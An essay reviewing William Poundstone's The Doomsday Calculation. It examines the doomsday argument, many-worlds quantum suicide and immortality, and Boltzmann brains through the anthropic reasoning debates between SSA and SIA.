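# William Poundstone on many-worlds, Boltzmann brains and fine-tuning

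## The book and its doomsday argument

*The Doomsday Calculation* (2019), published in Britain as *How to Predict Everything*, is a popular science book by William Poundstone, an American writer who studied physics at MIT. The book is about the doomsday argument, according to which our position among all human births is evidence that humanity will end sooner than we would otherwise think. The argument relies only on a count of the people born so far and a rule for reasoning about one's own place in that count, without any facts about asteroids, pandemics or nuclear weapons.

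This kind of probability is self-locating, meaning that it concerns who, where or when one is rather than what the world is like. Physicists encounter it whenever a theory implies that observers exist in many different situations. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch, so someone playing Russian roulette with a quantum trigger always survives in some branch. Some cosmological theories predict that most observers are Boltzmann brains, which form by random fluctuation and have memories of a past that never happened. Life apparently could not have existed if the physical constants were slightly different. Some physicists explain this by proposing a multiverse, a large set of universes or cosmic regions whose constants may differ.

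According to Leon (2020), who reviewed the book for the bookseller NHBS, it has two halves. The first introduces Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, and then the doomsday argument and twelve common refutations that Poundstone thinks fail. The second applies the same style of reasoning to other questions: whether we live in a computer simulation, whether a physics experiment could destroy the universe, whether to fear artificial intelligence, how common intelligent life is, and what to make of many-worlds and fine-tuning.

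### Gott's rule and the figure of 760 years

Poundstone's favoured version of the argument comes from the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott III. In 1969 Gott visited the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old, and assumed that there was nothing special about the timing of his visit. There was then an even chance that he had come during the middle half of the Wall's life. If he had come at the start of that period, a quarter of the Wall's life was over and it would stand for another 24 years. If he had come at the end, three quarters was over and it would stand for another two years and eight months. The Wall fell 20 years after his visit, which is within that range.

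The general rule appeared in *Nature*, in Gott's *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993). Suppose that an observer arrives at a random moment in the total duration of something. The future is at least Y times as long as the past only if the observer has arrived within the first 1/(1 + Y) of that duration, so

P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y).

Putting Y = 1/39 gives a probability of 39/40, and Y = 39 gives 1/40. The difference, 95 percent, is the chance that the future lasts between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. For a species 200,000 years old, the interval runs from about 5,100 years to 7.8 million years.

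Poundstone's headline figure is much shorter because he counts births instead of years. In *A math equation that predicts the end of humanity*, an essay for Vox, Poundstone (2019) starts from the demographers' estimate that about 100 billion people have lived so far. If one's birth falls at a random place among all human births, it has an even chance of being in the second half, in which case no more than another 100 billion births will follow. At about 130 million births a year, those births would take roughly 760 years. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* uses slightly higher figures, 117 billion past births and 132 million a year, and gets a 50 percent interval of 295 to 2,659 years.

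Measured in calendar time, Gott's rule gives our species an even chance of lasting another 200,000 years, more than 250 times the 760 years obtained by counting births. The two answers differ because births now come far faster than they did for most of human history, so a random human is more likely than a random moment in the life of the species to fall in a crowded century. Counting births is the natural choice when sampling people, but converting births back into years requires an assumption about future birth rates. Holger Bech Nielsen, a physicist who arrived at the doomsday argument independently, pointed out that a sharp fall in the birth rate could postpone the end. Poundstone finds little comfort in this, since a catastrophe that left a handful of survivors might cause the fall.

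In his FAQ on *The Doomsday Calculation*, Poundstone writes that he first thought the argument was "completely nuts", a classic paradox with a mistake hidden somewhere. He now thinks that Gott's version contains no error and that, given its modest assumptions, its predictions are valid statements of probability. He also does not find them very shocking, since anyone who worries seriously about nuclear war, bioterrorism, climate change and AI may think even odds of humanity surviving another 760 years rather good.

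### The Carter–Leslie version

The astrophysicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a different version, in which people start with their own estimate of humanity's prospects and then revise it. Monton and Kierland observe in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* that this revision is always towards an earlier end. Gott's rule can move an estimate in either direction, so someone who saw almost no hope of humanity lasting a million years would become more optimistic on adopting it.

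The physicist Ken Olum gives an example that shows the size of the Carter–Leslie revision. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (2000), he considers only two possibilities for the number of humans who will ever be born, 200 billion and 200 trillion. Suppose the two start out equally probable. Your birth rank is around 100 billion, a rank that someone holds in either case.

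The next step relies on the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the rule that one should reason as if one were a random member of all actual observers in one's reference class, which here is all humans who ever live. Under SSA, the chance of having any particular birth rank is 1 in 200 billion if the total is small and 1 in 200 trillion if it is large. The evidence therefore favours the smaller total by 1,000 to 1, and its probability rises from 50 percent to 99.9 percent. Someone who began by giving the smaller total a one in a thousand chance would end at about even odds.

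Olum objects that if 200 trillion people are going to exist, there are a thousand times as many opportunities for you to be one of them. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence favours hypotheses on which more observers exist, so the probability of each hypothesis is multiplied by its number of observers. This exactly cancels the doomsday argument's factor favouring smaller populations, whatever totals one chooses.

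| | 200 billion births | 200 trillion births |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 1 | 1 |
| Relative chance of your birth rank | 1,000 | 1 |
| Odds under SSA alone | 1,000 | 1 |
| SIA's weight for the number of observers | 1 | 1,000 |
| Odds after SIA and birth rank | 1 | 1 |

Whether to accept SIA depends on how one treats people who might have existed but do not. In a thought experiment that Olum takes from Leslie and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom say you should be 99 percent confident of heads. Olum compares two ways of running this as an ordinary experiment. If the experimenter picks subjects at random from a large pool, being picked is evidence for tails, and your low room number then brings the odds back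 to even. If she has promised you a place however the coin lands, your low room number is evidence for heads. But she cannot have promised everyone a place, because there are only ten if the coin lands heads. Olum concludes that coming into existence resembles the random draw, since nobody was guaranteed a place in the world.

That seems to me-or-anyone intuition has a price, however, which is that SIA favours heavily populated universes before anyone has looked through a telescope.

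 Critics regard that built-in preference as a reason to reject SIA.

SSA has its own problem, which is how to choose the reference class. Olum changes the coin toss so that heads produces ten humans, and tails produces the same ten humans plus 990 chimpanzees. You are a human in one of the first ten rooms. Under SSA, your confidence in heads depends on whether chimpanzees belong to your reference class, even though you know you are not a chimpanzee. In the doomsday argument, it is similarly unclear whether the reference class includes Neanderthals or whatever our descendants may become.

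Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that this difficulty is only apparent. They ask how probable it is that a person with exactly your memories exists and is also the one "selected" from the population. Your birth rank is part of that description, so a larger total gives you no extra places to appear. The existence term only rules out totals smaller than your rank, and the selection term contributes a factor of 1/N, where N is the total number of people. If you count the whole genus *Homo* instead of *Homo sapiens*, the factor is still 1/N, with N now the total for the larger group, but your birth rank is higher and so the expected end is later. They conclude that the two calculations address different questions and do not conflict. This is a good reply to the charge of arbitrariness, but it does not require anyone to include the selection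 term. The statistician Radford Neal leaves it out, which removes the doomsday shift.

The figure of 1,000 to 1 also depends heavily on considering only two totals. Schwarz, in *Reasoning about doom*, spreads the starting probability evenly over every total from 1 to 10¹⁰⁰. After applying SSA, a total of exactly 100 billion is still a thousand times as probable as a total of exactly 100 trillion, but there are vastly more large totals than small ones. Each tenfold range has the same probability, so for someone with a birth rank of 100 billion, the chance that the total stays below a trillion is only about 1 percent. Schwarz suggests a cleaner test, in which a device will destroy humanity if an unmeasured digit of some physical constant is even, and will secure our survival for millions of years if it is odd. This case really does have just two possibilities with equal starting odds, and under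 SSA we should be almost certain that the digit is even, which seems unreasonable.

### Caves's objection

Monton and Kierland show that Gott's rule contains a starting probability, although it appears to need none. The rule follows exactly if the probability of each total duration T is at first proportional to 1/T and SSA-style sampling supplies a second factor of 1/T. The same holds for births, so Poundstone's 760 years also depends on this starting assumption. In *The Doomsday Argument Is Doomed*, an attack on an essay Poundstone wrote for the *Wall Street Journal*, the statistician Briggs similarly objects that the answer depends on what one assumes about the possible totals, which birth rank alone cannot supply.

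The physicist Carlton Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, accepts that half of all things now in progress are in the first half of their lives, but this is trivial and applies to something whose age is unknown. Once you learn the age, you should rule out the durations that are now impossible and keep your previous relative probabilities for the rest. The sampling factor of 1/T drops out because long-lasting things are also more likely to be in progress when you come across them. SIA cancels the doomsday shift in the same way. Gott's rule then follows only from a starting probability proportional to 1/T², which favours short durations more steeply than 1/T does and contains no characteristic time scale.

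Most things do have such a scale. Gott's rule would give a 60-year-old an even chance of reaching 120. To make the point, Caves compiled a notarized list of 24 dogs belonging to people in the physics department at the University of New Mexico and picked out the six that were more than ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each, at two to one in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. By Gott's rule, the bets were worth an expected $3,000 to Gott. Gott declined. All six dogs had died by 2008, so Caves would have won $6,000.

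In Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), Gott replied that the bet was biased and that the rule works for a dog picked at random from the whole list. He also told Glanz, in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (2000), that the formula is useful where prior information is weak, such as for the duration of intelligent species. Monton and Kierland defend Gott along these lines. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been shooting for minutes and another that has been shooting for years. They argue that it would be odd for the visitor not to expect the second to keep going longer. Monton had earlier argued against Gott in *Gott's Doomsday Argument* (2001), written with Roush, but added a note in 2005 saying that Gott was "mostly right".

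The two camps are closer than the wager suggests. Caves too calls Gott's rule the "best bet" when no time scale is identifiable. They still disagree about whether humanity is such a case, and here Poundstone seems too generous in calling the assumptions modest. He cites nuclear war, bioterrorism and climate change to make 760 years sound reasonable, but an estimate of how likely these are in a given century would supply a time scale. The rule is valid only for someone who has no such estimate, because anyone who has one would be ignoring evidence by using the rule.

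### From doomsday to physics

In the FAQ, Poundstone says these ideas are perhaps most important for three questions other than the end of the world: why we see no extraterrestrials, whether we live in a simulation, and whether our world is part of a multiverse. According to the publisher's description on Hachette Book Group's page for *The Doomsday Calculation*, Bayes's theorem can also "lay odds" on the many-worlds interpretation being correct.

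Reviewers liked the book's energy but were less sure of its depth. Leon, the NHBS reviewer, praised the "really concise explanations" of many-worlds but found the treatment of fine-tuning and the multiverse perhaps too brief, with cosmic inflation, the idea that space once expanded faster than light, mentioned so casually that a reader might miss how strange it is. Kirkus Reviews was enthusiastic about *The Doomsday Calculation* but warned that there is "perhaps less than meets the eye" because the answers are always probabilities. RealClearBooks' *How Much Time Do We Have Left?* admired how Poundstone argues persuasively for one view and then for its opposite. Leon, Kirkus and the publisher do not mention Boltzmann brains.

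Many-worlds also bears on the doomsday argument. Olum points out that if a quantum event decides God's coin toss, and many-worlds is true, then both groups of people exist, ten in one branch and a thousand in the other. Even defenders of the doomsday argument agree that it does not apply in that case. Olum considers this a problem for their position, since the likelihood of a disaster should not depend on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct.

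## Many-worlds, quantum suicide and quantum immortality

Olum's complaint depends on the assumption that many-worlds changes what people should expect to happen to them. Physicists and philosophers disagree about whether it does, because if every outcome occurs, it isn't obvious what it means for one to be more probable than another.

### Everett's answer to the measurement problem

Quantum mechanics describes a physical system with a wave function, which changes smoothly and deterministically as long as nobody measures anything. The wave function can combine states that would ordinarily exclude one another. The spin of an electron, for example, can be in the state

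a|up⟩ + b|down⟩,

where the numbers a and b are amplitudes. A physicist who measures the spin never sees a mixture. She sees "up" with probability |a|² or "down" with probability |b|², which is the Born rule. Textbooks add that the wave function "collapses" at that moment to the state she saw. But she and her equipment consist of atoms that obey the same deterministic law, and nothing in that law produces a collapse. This is the measurement problem.

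Hugh Everett's solution, in his doctoral dissertation of 1957, was to drop the collapse. If the deterministic law applies to everything, the measurement leaves the electron and the physicist together in the state

a|up⟩|she sees up⟩ + b|down⟩|she sees down⟩.

Each term is a branch. The branches stop affecting one another through decoherence, in which the surroundings pick up a record of the result, so each version of her sees one definite result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* lists the removal of randomness from physics among the interpretation's benefits.

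Everettians must then explain why experiments look random. Counting branches gives the wrong answer. If |a|² is 0.9, one kind of successor still sees "up" and one sees "down", yet laboratories find "up" nine times in ten. Everettians therefore use branch weight, the squared amplitude of each branch, and have to explain why it should guide anyone's expectations. David Deutsch and David Wallace derive this rule from axioms about rational choice. Lev Vaidman, and later Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll, appeal to self-locating probability, since after the split but before looking at the result, the physicist does not know which branch she is on. Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty in the Universal Wave Function?*, finds problems with that proposal.

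Carter (2012), of the Carter–Leslie argument, presents his own version of many-worlds in *Classical Anthropic Everett model*. He says the word "branches" misleadingly suggests that worlds continually multiply. In his model, worlds are conserved, and observation only sorts them more finely. Chance determines only which person one is and at what moment. The probability of being a particular person at a particular moment is proportional to the weight of the branch multiplied by the person's rate of conscious thought at that moment.

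### Quantum suicide

One of Poundstone's readers on Goodreads lists quantum immortality and a "quantum suicide machine" among the "mind games" in *The Doomsday Calculation*.

In the quantum suicide thought experiment, a quantum event with even odds decides whether an observer lives or dies. Under many-worlds, she then lives in one branch and dies in another. The argument is that, since nobody experiences being dead, she should expect to find herself alive however many times the event is repeated. Quantum immortality extends this argument to every danger a person might face.

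The physicist Euan Squires described the idea in *The Mystery of the Quantum World* (1986). The roboticist Hans Moravec published it independently in 1987, and the physicist Max Tegmark formalized it in 1998. Everett never wrote about it, and his biographers disagree about whether he believed in his own immortality. Eugene Shikhovtsev, relying on Keith Lynch's memories of 1979 and 1980, writes that Everett "firmly believed" many-worlds guaranteed it. Peter Byrne reports that Everett discussed quantum suicide privately but thinks it unlikely that he held this view, since it guarantees only that most of one's copies will die. Siegfried writes in *The Many Worlds of Hugh Everett III*, a review of Byrne's biography, that Everett had by 1980 spent his career on secret military analysis. Everett died in 1982 at the age of 51. Neither biographer offers strong evidence, since Shikhovtsev relies on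 one acquaintance's memories and Byrne argues from what Everett ought to have believed.

### Is survival evidence for many-worlds?

Suppose the observer survives ten rounds. If there is only one world, the probability of this was (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* uses the term "immortalists" for those who think one should always expect to survive. They say that under many-worlds the probability was 1. If they are right, then by Bayes's theorem her survival favours many-worlds by 1,024 to 1. If she began by giving many-worlds a 1 percent chance, she should now give it 91 percent.

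Mortalists use branch weight. The survivor's branch has a weight of 1/1,024, the same as the probability of survival in a single world, so she has learned nothing about which theory is true and should keep her credence at 1 percent. Bystanders learn nothing on either view, because their chance of seeing her survive is 1 in 1,024 whichever theory is true.

The philosopher David Papineau gives the mortalists' main argument. Many-worlds guarantees that someone survives, but the observer's evidence is that *she* survived, which is no more likely than before. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* objects that this distinction requires a fact about who she is beyond her memories and character. Many Everettians agree with Derek Parfit that there is no such fact. On Parfit's view, when a person splits, every successor with the right psychological continuity has an equal claim to be that person.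 Only one successor is left after the tenth round, so "I am the survivor" adds nothing to "there is a survivor". Papineau's argument would work on David Lewis's view that there were several people all along, alike in every detail until their branches diverged, and that she has now found out which of them she was. But Carroll, for one, rejects any "mystical essence" that could make two otherwise identical people different.

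A second problem is that the philosopher Roger White uses the same reasoning to argue that a multiverse cannot explain fine-tuning. He argues that having many universes makes it likely that some universe permits life, but no more likely that this one does. Papineau, Wallace and Carroll have all expressed sympathy for the multiverse explanation, so they need to explain why the two cases differ.

This is an effective argument against those three, but it does not establish the figure of 1,024 to 1. In ten ordinary spin measurements, any particular sequence of results has a probability of 1/1,024 in a single world, while under many-worlds somebody is certain to see it. If that were enough to favour many-worlds, every such experiment would be strong evidence for it, whatever the results. The paper's answer is that an observer could have found herself with a different result in an ordinary measurement,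 but could not have found herself dead. But that is also true in a single world. If she ignores the possibility of her death under many-worlds but counts it under a single world, the comparison will naturally favour many-worlds. An immortalist can reply that a single world might have contained no survivor, while many-worlds was bound to contain one. That is true, but the reply assumes that the evidence is only that someone survived, which Papineau denies.

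Carter agrees with the mortalists on this point. He thinks no observation can distinguish his many-worlds model from the corresponding single-world model in which what happens is random.

### Should anyone expect to survive?

What the observer should expect before the event is a separate question. Papineau says she should expect each future in proportion to its weight, whether or not she survives in it. He thinks immortalists wrongly apply the survivor's certainty after the event to the situation before it. Carroll argues that an observer's successors are different people once they have split, so the survival of some does not benefit those who die. Wallace's decision theory implies that anyone who prefers life to death must also prefer living in the high-weight branches and dying in the low-weight ones to the reverse. He admits, though, that his objections are not a "knock-down refutation".

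Sebens objects that if there is any delay between the branching and the death, there are briefly several copies of the observer, only some of whom will live. Each of them should give herself the ordinary chance of survival, even if the moment is too short for her to think about it. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* therefore considers only cases without a delay, such as vacuum decay, in which a bubble of lower-energy space would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path without warning. Even then, there is no delay only if branching spreads no faster than light. If the whole universe branches at once, people in the path of a distant bubble are on a doomed branch long before it reaches them.

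The paper's best case for immortalism separates the question of what will happen from the question of where one will find oneself. The Born rule answers the first. The second arises only if one has a living successor, much as the question of what home my child would have arises only if I have a child. Futures without a successor are therefore irrelevant to it. Decision theory cannot settle the dispute, because it takes as given which outcomes a person cares about.

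The distinction is fair, but it does not help someone deciding whether to take a risk. She needs to know how likely she is to have no successor and how much she should mind, and she can't learn either from a question that assumes she will have one. The paper concedes that there may be no objective answer to what she should value. In that case, immortalism is a preference some people might have, and many-worlds gives nobody a reason to adopt it.

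Carter's rule also shows how little weight the surviving branches have. Suppose that the rounds are equally spaced. The interval before the first round has a weight of 1, the next has 1/2, then 1/4, and so on. Even if the rounds continue forever, all the later intervals together have a weight of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, the same as the first interval. An observer should therefore not expect to find herself far along an improbable run of survival. Tegmark came to a similar view and now thinks that the experimenter should expect only the normal chance of surviving.

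### Why ordinary death is different

Even in its original form, the argument does not apply to how people actually die. In *Schrödinger's Rabbits*, Bruce (2004) reports Tegmark's three conditions for the thought experiment: the outcome must depend on a quantum event, the observer must lose consciousness before she could learn the outcome, and she must have practically no chance of merely being injured. Most accidents and illnesses fail to meet at least one condition. Dying is usually a gradual loss of awareness, with no sharp line between branches that contain an observer and branches that do not. Tegmark expects to fade away gently even if many-worlds is true.

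Orzel (2011), in *You Will Never Die*, finds this evasive. Gradual processes consist of a vast number of quantum events, so there should be some branch in which consciousness never fades. He sees no reason for an immortalist to stop short of that conclusion, except to avoid sounding like a "New Age loon".

Orzel is right that such branches should exist, but branches in which the person is barely conscious have far more weight. Someone who expects to find herself in some branch where she is aware at all should therefore expect to be only dimly aware. The cosmologist Anthony Aguirre makes this point in *Cosmological Koans* (2019) and adds that if consciousness were either on or off, the same argument would imply that nobody could experience falling asleep. David Lewis, who rejected many-worlds, thought immortalism had a "terrifying corollary". Survival would be certain but good health would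 not, so a person should expect to deteriorate forever without dying.

Aguirre warns that it would be "foolish (and selfish) in the extreme" to let quantum immortality guide any life-and-death decision. Mortalists and immortalists can agree on this, since both accept that the branches in which a person dies are real, and so is the grief of the people left behind in them.

### Does survival in some branches answer the doomsday argument?

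If many-worlds is true, humanity presumably lasts for millions of years in some branches, but this does not make our prospects any better. Suppose that branches in which humanity dies out within a thousand years have 90 percent of the weight. Anyone who goes by branch weight should then be 90 percent confident that humanity will die out in that time, just as in a single world with the same odds. Immortalism does not improve humanity's prospects either, because it implies only that each person will be alive in some branch, and there may be hardly anyone else in it.

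A science-fiction story in *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* describes a whole society becoming immortalist. Humanity comes to depend on a new kind of fusion reactor. After more than twenty years, physicists discover that the reactors should be triggering vacuum decay so often that nobody can expect to live another five minutes. They conclude that many-worlds is true and that the reactors have been destroying almost every branch. People are terrified at first, but they get used to it and leave the reactors running. The author takes this to show that immortalism is the easier view to live with. The story works better as a warning, because by the characters' own physics every hour of operation wipes out nearly all of humanity's remaining future, and under their new philosophy their survival can never count as evidence about the danger.

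Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, argues that the existence of other worlds makes our situation look worse. Leslie and Olum both considered a case in which a fair coin decides each civilisation's fate. Gerig thinks this misses the point, because the question is how biased the coin is. If we already know that it is fair, we know how often civilisations end early.

Gerig imagines that God puts people into numbered rooms. If the Devil exists, he stops God after ten people. Otherwise, there will be a million. You are in room 7. If there is only one civilisation, a larger population makes your existence more likely, which cancels the doomsday shift, as Olum says. But if there are enough civilisations, every possible person almost certainly exists somewhere, whether civilisations are small or large, so nothing cancels the shift. You are then 100,000 times as likely to be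 in room 7 if all civilisations have ten people as if they all have a million. Gerig concludes that many civilisations exist and that nearly all of them, including ours, die out early.

The result depends on treating your existence as a yes-or-no matter. Olum's version of SIA counts observers, and a universe of large civilisations has 100,000 times as many as one with the same number of small civilisations. The two factors then cancel again, however many civilisations there are. Gerig caps the bonus to stop people from favouring any theory, however outlandish, that multiplies observers. But he then treats you as a random draw from all the instances of yourself, ignoring branch weight, which is a serious problem if branching itself creates the instances.

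### Wilson's quantum doomsday argument

Wilson (2017), in *The Quantum Doomsday Argument*, shows how serious. Suppose that every branch splits in two once a second. After n seconds there are 2ⁿ branches, which is more than at all earlier steps put together, since

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1.

Whenever the process stops, more than half of all the branch-stages that ever exist belong to the final second. If you reason as a random member of the whole population across branches, as SSA would suggest, you should conclude that the end is very near. Actual branching is much faster, with decoherence taking around 10⁻²⁰ seconds, so the argument implies that society will end almost immediately. A personal version, which counts the stages of one life instead of people, implies that you will die almost immediately.

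SIA would cancel this shift as it cancels the ordinary one. Wilson is reluctant to rely on it, partly because it would automatically favour many-worlds over any single-world theory. It would also settle what branching is. On the usual view, branches overlap, so many futures share a single past. On an alternative view, worlds are separate from the beginning and merely match until they diverge. Diverging worlds contain as many early stages of a person as late ones, so they produce no quantum doomsday shift. They also contain far more people in total, so SIA favours them too. The overlapping view seems to fare worse whether or not one accepts SIA. Wilson finds it suspicious that a rule about evidence should decide a metaphysical question that the physics leaves open.

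His solution is to use branch weight. If a branch of weight 1 splits evenly in two, and this happens ten times over, the result is 1,024 branches, each with a weight of 1/1,024. Later times therefore contain more branches but the same total weight. If your confidence in being on a given branch has to match its weight, the growing number of branches gives you no reason to think that you are near the end. The same rule blocks quantum immortality, because the branches in which you die keep their full weight.

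Wilson must still explain why one should spread confidence evenly over people within a branch but not over people in different branches. The rule comes from the philosopher Adam Elga, who applied it only to positions within a single possible world. Wilson proposes that each Everett branch is a possible world, and that the actual world is whichever branch one is in. Elga's rule then needs no modification. The ordinary doomsday argument still holds, since it only compares people within one branch.

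It also follows that a quantum coin toss is no different from any other coin toss, so the doomsday argument no longer depends on which interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct. That answers Olum's complaint but gives no new reason to accept SSA. The weak point is the claim that other branches are mere possibilities from our perspective, since many-worlds takes them to be physically real. The philosopher Huw Price argues that people may care about anything that exists, including other branches. Wilson replies that "exists" in Price's principle should cover only the actual world, which is reasonable for someone who already accepts Wilson's account of actuality but won't persuade anyone else.

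## Boltzmann brains

Branching increases the number of observers in many-worlds, and cosmology can also allow for more observers if random motion has enough time to assemble a brain. Poundstone does not mention Boltzmann brains in the FAQ, so the argument here comes from physicists.

### Why a lone brain is likelier than a universe

The idea goes back to the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who explained entropy by counting. The molecules of a gas have vastly more ways of spreading through a room than of crowding into one corner, so they almost always spread. The entropy S of a state is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside. Entropy therefore tends to rise, but nothing forbids it from falling. The probability that random motion lowers it by ΔS is proportional to

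e^(−ΔS).

In 1896 Boltzmann suggested that the universe might be in equilibrium, the state of maximum entropy, and that we live in a galaxy-sized region that has fluctuated out of it. Carroll (2017) recounts in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* that Arthur Eddington found the flaw in 1931. Observers can exist without a whole galaxy around them, so if our surroundings were a fluctuation, the smallest one capable of producing us would be by far the most probable, and everything beyond it should be in disorder. Richard Feynman also taught first-year students that, on Boltzmann's hypothesis, every part of the world we had never looked at before should turn out to be "mixed up".

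In 2004 the cosmologists Albrecht and Sorbo calculated a simple example in *Can the universe afford inflation?*. Suppose that all the radiation in one cubic centimetre of a box squeezes by chance into a cubic millimetre. Squeezing two cubic centimetres of radiation into the same space is less probable by a factor of about e^(500,000,000), because more of the box has to leave equilibrium. The most probable fluctuation that accounts for everything you know is therefore just your brain, which forms for a moment with "memories" of pictures from the Hubble telescope and then dissolves.

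On a young planet near a star, evolution is a much easier way to make a brain than chance fluctuation. But a planet and a star are themselves very far from equilibrium, and chance is far less likely to produce them than to produce the brain directly. The brain's memories do not require a real past either. A photograph of a birthday party could form by fluctuation without any party having taken place, and Carroll points out that the same is true of a memory.

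Albrecht and Sorbo hoped that cosmic inflation would solve the problem. If one small patch fluctuates and then inflates into a universe with many brains, each brain could be much less improbable. They calculated that this route is overwhelmingly likely. Dyson, Kleban and Susskind had earlier calculated that it is overwhelmingly unlikely, treating the space inside an observer's horizon as the whole universe.

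### Why an accelerating universe would produce so many

For most of the twentieth century, cosmologists had no reason to worry about Boltzmann brains. A universe that collapsed would end too soon for brains to form, and one that expanded for ever would thin out until nothing was left to make them from. Then in 1998 astronomers found that the expansion is accelerating. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a fixed energy of empty space. If this energy stays constant, our universe will approach de Sitter space, which is empty apart from that energy. A horizon surrounds every observer there, and light from beyond it can never reach them. Gary Gibbons and Stephen Hawking showed that such an observer would detect faint thermal radiation. *Boltzmann brains and the scale-factor cutoff measure of the multiverse* (2008) gives the radiation's temperature as 2.3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. The far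 future would then closely resemble the eternal warm gas that Boltzmann imagined.

Carroll estimates how often a brain would form in it. He assumes that a working brain needs at least 6 × 10²³ protons and neutrons, which is about a gram of matter. That gram contains as much energy as roughly 10⁶⁶ particles of the radiation, so making the brain uses up that many particles and lowers the entropy by about 10⁶⁶. The rate is therefore around e^(−10⁶⁶). Carroll applies this rate to two imaginary universes, each as large as the part of ours that we can see. One ends at about the present age of our universe, and the other lasts long enough for its contents to return by chance to something like an earlier state.

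| | Lasts 10¹⁸ seconds | Lasts e^(10¹²²) seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary observers | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ | 10¹¹ to 10¹²⁴ |
| Boltzmann brains | practically none | about e^(10¹²²) |

The number of ordinary observers is the same in both cases because they depend on stars, which burn out. The definition of a brain hardly matters. If a brain needed a thousand times as much matter, the exponent in the rate would be 10⁶⁹ instead of 10⁶⁶, which is still negligible beside 10¹²².

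### Page's argument that the universe must decay

Don Page, a physicist at the University of Alberta, treats our observations as a random draw from all the observations anyone ever makes. In the long-lived universe, nearly all of these belong to Boltzmann brains. Very few of the brains' observations would be as orderly as ours, because experience can be scrambled in far more ways than it can be coherent. Some fluctuations would include a solar system around the brain, but brains with no surroundings would be far more common. A theory that predicts such a universe therefore gives observations like ours a tiny probability, and by Bayes's theorem our orderly experience counts heavily against it.

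From this Page (2006), in *Is Our Universe Likely to Decay within 20 Billion Years?*, concludes that the universe will not last. He supposes that it ends by vacuum decay, the expanding bubble of destruction that also featured in the debate over quantum immortality. Let A be the rate at which bubbles form in a given volume of space and period of time. Bubbles destroy space while the expansion creates more of it, and the total amount that ever survives for brains to form in is finite only if

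A > 9H⁴/4π,

where H is the rate of expansion in the far future, about 1/(16 billion years). At the slowest rate of decay that satisfies this condition, and with the measurements of the expansion most favourable to survival, our universe has an even chance of ending within 19 billion years. With the average measurements of the time, the figure is 15.7 billion.

The danger to anyone alive today is small. Page's minimum rate implies a one in a billion chance per century that everyone dies at once, which for a world population of seven billion is about seven expected deaths per century. In a later paper, *Is Our Universe Decaying at an Astronomical Rate?*, he notes that nobody would have time to feel pain and that there would be no grieving survivors.

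Page acknowledges that the decay rate has to fall within a narrow range, which in one model requires the mass of a hypothetical particle, the gravitino, to be right to within about 0.6 percent. If decay were much faster, nobody would be here to observe it, but that doesn't explain why it isn't slower. If other regions of a multiverse decay more slowly, their Boltzmann brains could still far outnumber us. In *Possible Anthropic Support for a Decaying Universe* (2009), Page tries to explain the coincidence by weighting each possible history by its number of observers per unit of spacetime instead of its total number. This favours universes that end early, but he describes himself as "still rather sceptical" of it.

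Dark energy, the name for whatever drives the acceleration, may also change over time. In 2006 Page considered that it might be a field slowly losing energy, in which case the acceleration could stop without any bubbles. In 2025 the DESI galaxy survey found hints that dark energy has been weakening. That would help avoid Boltzmann brains only if dark energy eventually falls to zero or below. If it settled at a small positive value, the universe would keep accelerating and there would still be plenty of time for the brains to form.

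### Comparison with the doomsday argument

Page calls his reasoning "a variant of the doomsday argument", and the steps do match.

| Step | Doomsday argument | Page's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A birth rank of about 100 billion | Orderly observations |
| Rival hypotheses | Few or many humans in total | A universe that ends early or lasts for ever |
| Random draw | From all humans | From all observations |
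| Effect of a longer future | Makes our birth rank less probable | Makes our orderly experience less probable |
| Conclusion | Humanity ends sooner than we thought | The universe ends before brains dominate |

The evidence is different, though, because later humans would be much like us except for their higher birth ranks, while most Boltzmann brains would have experiences quite unlike ours. Our orderly experience therefore distinguishes us from most of them, and we can recognize it without knowing our birth ranks. The ratio is also far more lopsided than Olum's 1,000 to 1.

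SIA cancels the doomsday shift, but it makes the Boltzmann brain problem worse. The two universes contain equally many ordinary observers, so for them the cancellation works as before. But the long-lived universe also contains enormous numbers of Boltzmann brains whose experiences match ours exactly. Under SIA these brains count too, so SIA favours that universe and implies that we are almost certainly Boltzmann brains. Anyone who relies on SIA to avoid the doomsday argument's conclusion needs some other reason to reject Boltzmann brains.

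### Are we entitled to assume that we are typical?

Hartle and Srednicki (2007), in *Are We Typical?*, reject the assumption that humans are a random draw from all intelligent beings. Suppose one theory predicts that intelligent beings in Jupiter's atmosphere far outnumber humans, and another predicts that there are none. It would be absurd to reject the first theory merely because it would make humans unusual. But we would in effect do so if we multiplied its probability by H/(H + J), the chance of drawing a human at random from H humans and J Jovians, even though nobody made such a draw. If noticing that you are human counted as a random draw, the two physicists could each notice it and square the factor. They call the mistake of assuming such a draw the "selection fallacy".

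On their view, a theory needs only to predict that our data exist somewhere. An eternal universe passes this test because ordinary observers live in it during the age of stars, however many Boltzmann brains come later. If they are right, both Page's argument and the doomsday argument fail.

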